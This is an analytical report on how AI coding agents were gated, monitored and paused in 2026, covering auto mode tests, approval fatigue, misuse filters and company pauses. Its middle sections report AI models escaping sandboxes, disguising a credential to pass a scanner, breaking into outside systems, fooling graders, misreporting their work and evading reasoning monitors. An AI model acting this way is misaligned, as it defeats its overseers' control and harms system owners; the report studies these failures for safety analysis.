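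### Permission modes in Claude Code

A Claude Code user can approve each action, confine the agent to a sandbox, switch off all checks, or use auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) charts these options by autonomy and security, and colours them by how much upkeep each needs. Security corresponds to a low probability of harm, while autonomy and low upkeep are both parts of usefulness.

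Switching off the checks needs no upkeep but gives no protection. The sandbox is safe, but the user has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Manual approval falls between these two options. Anthropic places auto mode at high autonomy and low upkeep, and expects its security to improve as the model that does the checking improves.

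Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, mainly for people who would otherwise turn the checks off. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, later versions start every interactive terminal session in auto mode.

### How auto mode keeps false blocks low

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Riskier ones, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the checking model. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and the second decision is final. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

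Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Check | False blocks (10,000 real actions) | Missed harm (52 real actions) | Missed harm (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

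The reasoning step can only release actions that the quick answer would have blocked, so it reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In these tests it released about 810 of 850 harmless actions and about five of the 52 dangerous ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the reasoning step is worthwhile unless a harm is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, that threshold falls to 77. A single false block is usually a minor problem, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. With the quick answer alone, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 with the full check.

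The 17% is nine of 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

### Whether people read approval prompts

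Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, arguing that people often approve actions without reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but careful users would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the actions were harmless. Codex's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people can reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

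A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

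| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have helped very little as a second check. They refused only 5% of the commands auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands the model missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed them. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, but testers who approve everything unread may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

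The testers weren't risking their own files, and a programmer might read more carefully when a command could delete a company's database. But programmers who have approved prompts for months may be less attentive than someone in a first session. Anthropic commissioned the study and had a product decision to justify. The 89% also covers only dangerous commands, so readers have to combine it with a false-block rate from a different test of an earlier version.

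If people in real use are anywhere near as inattentive as the testers, auto mode is both safer and less disruptive than manual approval. Suppose 100 of a million actions are dangerous and manual approval would ask about every action. People who refuse 14% of dangerous actions would answer a million prompts and let 86 dangerous actions through. Auto mode would let 11 to 17 through and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless actions.

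For a person who reads every prompt and catches 95 of the 100, manual approval is safer than auto mode but less useful, so both are on the frontier. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Users also weaken manual approval by avoiding the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among Codex users. When a principal requires manual approval, the agent may therefore have much closer to full access.

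### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

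These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the order could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, severe harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

The kind of work may also differ between auto mode and manual sessions. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If other users do the same, manual sessions have more opportunities for severe harm, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Session length probably has the opposite effect, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

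Neither comparison shows how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary use, so nobody can use them to calculate how many harms auto mode prevents. Counting blocks doesn't help much either, because the check sometimes blocks harmless actions. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its session transcripts, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, sessions of 26 harmless actions would produce about the same share.

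### Whether auto mode makes people more productive

According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This is convenient for people who want to leave the agent alone, but it follows almost directly from removing the prompts, which switching off the checks would also do. The figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agent does in the longer stretches.

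Anthropic's other figure is a closer measure of usefulness. People who use auto mode on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Until August, though, users had to choose auto mode, and those who did were probably different to begin with. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro who had started building his own version before Anthropic released one, and who usually runs three or four sessions at once. He would probably have produced more pull requests than his colleagues in any mode. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality or how long people spend reviewing them.

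The change of default offers a better way to measure the effect. Auto mode became the default for team plans on 14 August, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how each group's output changed after that date, keeping team users who switched back in the team group. This would remove most of the bias that comes from comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, provided nothing else affected only one of the groups.

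Auto mode also uses some extra computation. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for this in August, so they no longer have a financial reason to avoid auto mode, but the company still pays for the computation.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Auto mode does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions overall and 70.3% of those that reached the checking model, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions that the model checked. Ji and colleagues note that their tasks differ too much from ordinary work for these rates to contradict Anthropic's. Most of the misses Anthropic examined also involved a mistake about consent, so auto mode seems to have trouble with ambiguity outside this test too.

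*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode with the paper's own system, Caper, on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm. Caper runs each command in an isolated environment, shows an approving model what the command did, and then keeps or undoes the result.

| Setup | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
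| Auto mode in Claude Code | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Caper outside Claude Code | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The agent without approval also ran outside Claude Code, so the last row is the best comparison for it. Outside Claude Code, Caper prevented about two thirds of the harm and reduced safe completions by about nine percentage points. Within Claude Code, Caper did better than auto mode on both measures, although the difference in safe completions is small enough to be due to chance. These rates may not apply to the product Anthropic sells, because Wu and colleagues used a different agent and a different checking model.

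Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether malicious text in web pages and other material could make agents do something harmful. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times per model. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with the checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two of 2,160 runs, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Automatic review helped more clearly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

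Another outside group, Apollo Research, supplied synthetic attacks that Anthropic used to strengthen auto mode. The share of these attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Without the false-block rates before and after, it is hard to tell whether the check became more accurate or just stricter. Anthropic says it mainly gave the model more information, such as whether a code repository is public, which could reduce both missed attacks and false blocks.

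### OpenAI's figures for Codex

Codex combines an automatic reviewer with a sandbox, so the reviewer has much less to check. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 in the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted people. The automatic reviewer refused seven of them. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

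In a sample of internal sessions, the reviewer rejected 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of those rejections were correct and should not count as false blocks. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their instructions.

Comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's would be misleading. The Codex reviewer blocks only 0.07% of all actions, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's test of harmless actions, largely because most Codex actions never reach the reviewer.

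### Misuse filters

Developers also use automatic checks to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. These filters make a model less useful by refusing some harmless requests and using extra computation. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, needed much less computation in 2026 than in 2025.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one model to check users' prompts and another to check the answers, using synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. An early prototype was hard to defeat but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It lowered the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

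Like auto mode, the 2026 version uses a check that takes little computation to decide which exchanges need one that takes more. The first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations that the model produces anyway. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag from it doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries.

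Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is the increase in the model's total refusal rate when the filter was added. It came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The second is the share of all queries that the new filter itself would refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give refusal rates for both generations that can be compared directly:

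| Filter | Extra computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, not 87%. Added computation fell far more. If the 2025 design adds 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

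The final system is better than the 2025 design on all three measures. The version with two classifiers refuses fewer queries than the final system but needs eight times as much extra computation, so a company that cared much more about refusals than about computation might still prefer it.

The evidence that the new filter is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence that it needs less computation. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in about 695,000 for the 2025 design. If the two were equally hard to defeat and the attempts were independent, the new filter would do at least this well about 15% of the time. Even if the two protect equally well, the new filter improves the trade-off between harm and usefulness, because it needs about a thirtieth of the computation and refuses fewer queries.

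## Decisions in 2026 to pause, restrict or withhold AI agents

Approval prompts and filters limit what an agent does while people are using it. A developer can also stop training or running an agent until it has better safeguards, release it without some of its functions, or withhold it. OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in 2026. Both companies still had their older models, so they gave up only the extra usefulness of a newer model in the meantime.

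| Company and time | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Not published |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
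| OpenAI, September | General access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | No end date |
| OpenAI, September | Training its most capable models and running them with tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November |

### An internal model that worked around its restrictions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The task's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, the model disguised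 a login credential to get it past a scanner that had blocked it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

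The model's persistence made it both useful and dangerous, but OpenAI published neither how often it caused harm nor how much usefulness was lost by restricting it. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it could run. Rating it as low severity is reasonable if nothing important was running on the machine, but not if the rating is based on the timeout.

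OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Without the number of sessions, this is weak evidence about the harm rate. Even 300 independent sessions without serious circumvention would rule out only rates above about 1%.

OpenAI tries such models in limited use on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every failure. This is persuasive, since its existing tests had missed both of these failures. But limited use can still affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already copied the method in their own entries. That did no obvious damage, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

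### The first training pause and GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which kinds of work could safely resume, giving priority to safety research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.

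GPT-6 Astra wasn't involved in the breach, but it gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

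OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. These results are evidence of how much damage the model could do, but the probability of harm also depends on whether people can misuse it and whether it attacks systems on its own.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks with decoy systems nearby that they could try to break into instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% instead of 56% for what seems to be the same test.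 *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, but if there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The result may not apply to other situations either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. These attacks were also simulated. Astra was therefore safer than its predecessor in one test of unauthorised hacking and more dangerous in another, so a principal would need to know which test resembles its own use.

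OpenAI released Astra but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. This keeps most of the model's usefulness if the danger lies mainly in those functions. But OpenAI warns that its checks on the general version may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a check interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in programs that use the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expected the checks to disrupt more work at launch than it ultimately intends, and did not say how often they block legitimate work.

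OpenAI did publish one figure, for monitoring in its research environments, which takes computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) being monitored, though this varies with the work. If the total amount of computation is fixed, the agents can do only about 83% as much work. Anthropic's latest misuse filter adds about 1%, but it checks conversations for forbidden content, while OpenAI's monitor investigates whole sequences of actions. The 20% excludes engineers' time and the delay to research. The usefulness lost to the two-week pause is harder to estimate, because something else might have delayed the release anyway.

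### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had been taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, in an outside company's environment that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement learning environments used to train such models. Anthropic told Axios that pausing some environments gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By the end of August, most of the training had resumed.

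Anthropic had begun other precautions months before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model that was learning to win rewards by fooling its graders. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and put them back only after repairs. Repairs like these may not require a lasting trade-off, since a broken task teaches a model little. The main drawback was that nobody could change the environments during that month.

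Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to test whether such environments cause dangerous behaviour. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment supports Anthropic's claim that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. But it concentrated the faulty environments, so it doesn't measure how much risk they add to a normal training mixture, or how much the freeze removed.

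Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. It later wrote in an assessment of the incidents that its checks before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had therefore let the models take actions whose risk it had underestimated, and a better trade-off between harm and usefulness would not have been enough to prevent that.

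Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and its product teams paused most new features. It set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Gizmodo notes that the company also decided in April not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic published no estimate of lost revenue or of the reduction in risk.

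### The second training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If this alert was one of those, the monitoring system detected the problem as planned, but the response was far too slow.

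OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents could not "trivially" reach the internet while hiding this from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying they couldn't do it at all. But OpenAI removed specific weaknesses during the pause, which is better evidence of lower risk than a promise to be more careful.

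OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without internet access. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Reuters reports that the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses during a pilot review. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

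OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and described its own work inaccurately. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The newspaper says the original report didn't identify them.

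GPT-6.1 was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes the decision as a choice between persistence and staying within limits. Each model was better on one of these measures. By keeping GPT-6, OpenAI gave up only the added persistence and any other improvements in GPT-6.1.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for complex professional projects, on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so users waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new version. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* explains that when a request is unclear, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, which may take more of users' attention than they want. OpenAI's guide suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible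 assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive. That is a sensible way to recover usefulness. The guide doesn't link the model's waiting to the problems with GPT-6.1.

It is unclear how much safer GPT-6.2 is than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI withheld. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. The fault may be milder in GPT-6.2, but outsiders would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and the passing mark, to tell whether the standard stayed the same.

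The blogger also objects that the new model's similar scores are less reassuring. The new model shows more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The objection is strong because OpenAI relies on both tests and monitors to justify the release.

### How developers choose precautions

These cases are relevant to a disagreement about why developers take some precautions and not others. In an account of the trade-off published by Redwood Research, Shlegeris takes the point of view of someone who wants to reduce risk and asks when a developer will choose the same precautions as that person.

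One developer that will do so shares the person's aims but is racing competitors. Shlegeris points out that anything that makes such a developer more capable should lead it to put more resources into safety, because further progress becomes less valuable to it. The effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors through products, new employees and hacking.

Another developer makes concessions, up to a fixed limit, to employees who understand the risks. These employees can bargain by threatening to quit, and they can see whether the developer keeps its word. If they and the developer disagree only about how likely a disaster is, they can also persuade it with evidence.

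An example with invented numbers shows how pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees can lead to worse choices. The developer is willing to accept a delay of four weeks:

| Precaution | Delay | Reduction in risk | Easy for outsiders to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the training systems | 3 weeks | 3 points | No |
| Monitor every agent | 1 week | 2 points | No |
| Demonstrate an emergency shut-off | 2 weeks | 0.5 points | Yes |

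A developer that trades efficiently isolates its systems and monitors its agents, which lowers the risk by 5 points. If legislators insist on the shut-off, the developer has time only for that and monitoring, and the reduction is 2.5 points. With a fifth week, it could replace monitoring with isolation, but the reduction would still be only 3.5 points. The reduction therefore depends on which measures outsiders demand as well as how much delay the developer accepts, so Shlegeris thinks "safety budget" stops being a useful idea here. Someone who wants less risk has to campaign for particular measures and consider how easy each is to explain, verify and pass into law. He thinks these situations are plausibly more important than those where concessions are efficient.

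A legal cap on the total risk would avoid the problem, but Shlegeris considers one unlikely. He expects companies to impose a risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than argue over the exact limit. People who think the risk is far lower needn't accept this reasoning. But the 2026 decisions support his doubts about official risk assessments in one respect, since neither company published a risk estimate that a regulator could have compared with a limit. American lawmakers' proposals after the summer's incidents included the AI Kill Switch Act, publicised by Rep. Lieu's office. The act centres on a particular measure instead of a limit on risk.

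Some features of the decisions are consistent with trading off the probability of harm against usefulness efficiently. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions instead of the whole model, and both companies resumed safer work before riskier work. Anthropic's changes in February and April also came before the summer's incidents had drawn attention to its training, and the public could not have checked them at the time, so outside pressure alone doesn't explain them well.

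The later pauses fit both explanations, because a serious incident gives a reasonable developer new evidence of risk and also makes outsiders demand action. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing which precautions each company rejected, what they would have cost and how much they would have reduced the risk. If a company rejected a cheap and effective measure in favour of a more visible one, that would be strong evidence that it was responding to pressure. The posts mostly describe what the companies did, so they don't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

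Outside reviews like the one by METR and Redwood may reduce the conflict between visible and effective precautions. The reviewers were able to examine the internal system and find a weakness in the monitoring that the public could not have found. If outsiders can check the measures that matter most, a developer has less reason to choose other measures for show. However, the reviewers would also need to verify the repairs.

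### Rivals and the cost of not acting

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), an anonymous blog post critical of the change, summarises the reasons for it. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt similar rules and that governments would legislate. OpenAI and Google published comparable policies, but no rival promised to stop training, and the American government passed no law. The new policy replaces some fixed thresholds with public safety goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as commitments. The blogger finds the argument pragmatic but "deeply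 unsettling". A further objection is that Anthropic would itself judge whether its lead was significant, so outsiders couldn't easily tell when the policy required a pause.

A simple model shows why a lead could matter even to a developer that cares only about safety. Suppose two companies each have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe if they continue and a 2% chance if they pause to improve their safeguards. If the developer pauses alone, its rival overtakes it, which the developer believes would add another 5 points of risk. Adding the risks gives these approximate totals:

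| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 12% | 8% |
| Developer pauses | 13% | 4% |

If the rival is certain to continue, the developer should continue too. But if the developer's lead is long enough to survive the pause, the extra 5 points disappear and pausing alone lowers the total from 12% to 8%, which is the argument for Anthropic's condition.

Even without a lead, the developer should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to pause too. That threshold rises to 60% if being overtaken would add 10 points instead of 5. The decision therefore depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its rival is. This danger is hard to measure, and a developer can easily exaggerate it.

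Commercial interests make a pause less likely. Suppose that being ahead is worth as much to each company as avoiding 5 percentage points of risk. Each would then continue even if it knew that the other would pause, and the total risk would be 12%, although both would prefer to pause together and face a risk of 4%. To pause, they would need an enforceable agreement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's August pause could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

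Anthropic's August post distinguishes a slowdown within one company from one across the industry. It supports "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and says this requires governments and companies to cooperate. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* observes that the company was slowing some of its own work while calling for a global slowdown. That is consistent with the model, in which a company can lose little enough from a partial pause to make it alone, while a full pause needs the rival to join. Because the August pauses were partial, they don't show whether Anthropic would stop a whole training run while a competitor was close behind.

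Verification mattered in practice in August 2026. When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic had recently insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. But Anthropic had probably already paused its riskier training environments by then, since it disclosed on 31 August that it had paused them for several weeks. A rival deciding in mid-August whether to slow down could not have taken that pause into account, because it was not yet public.
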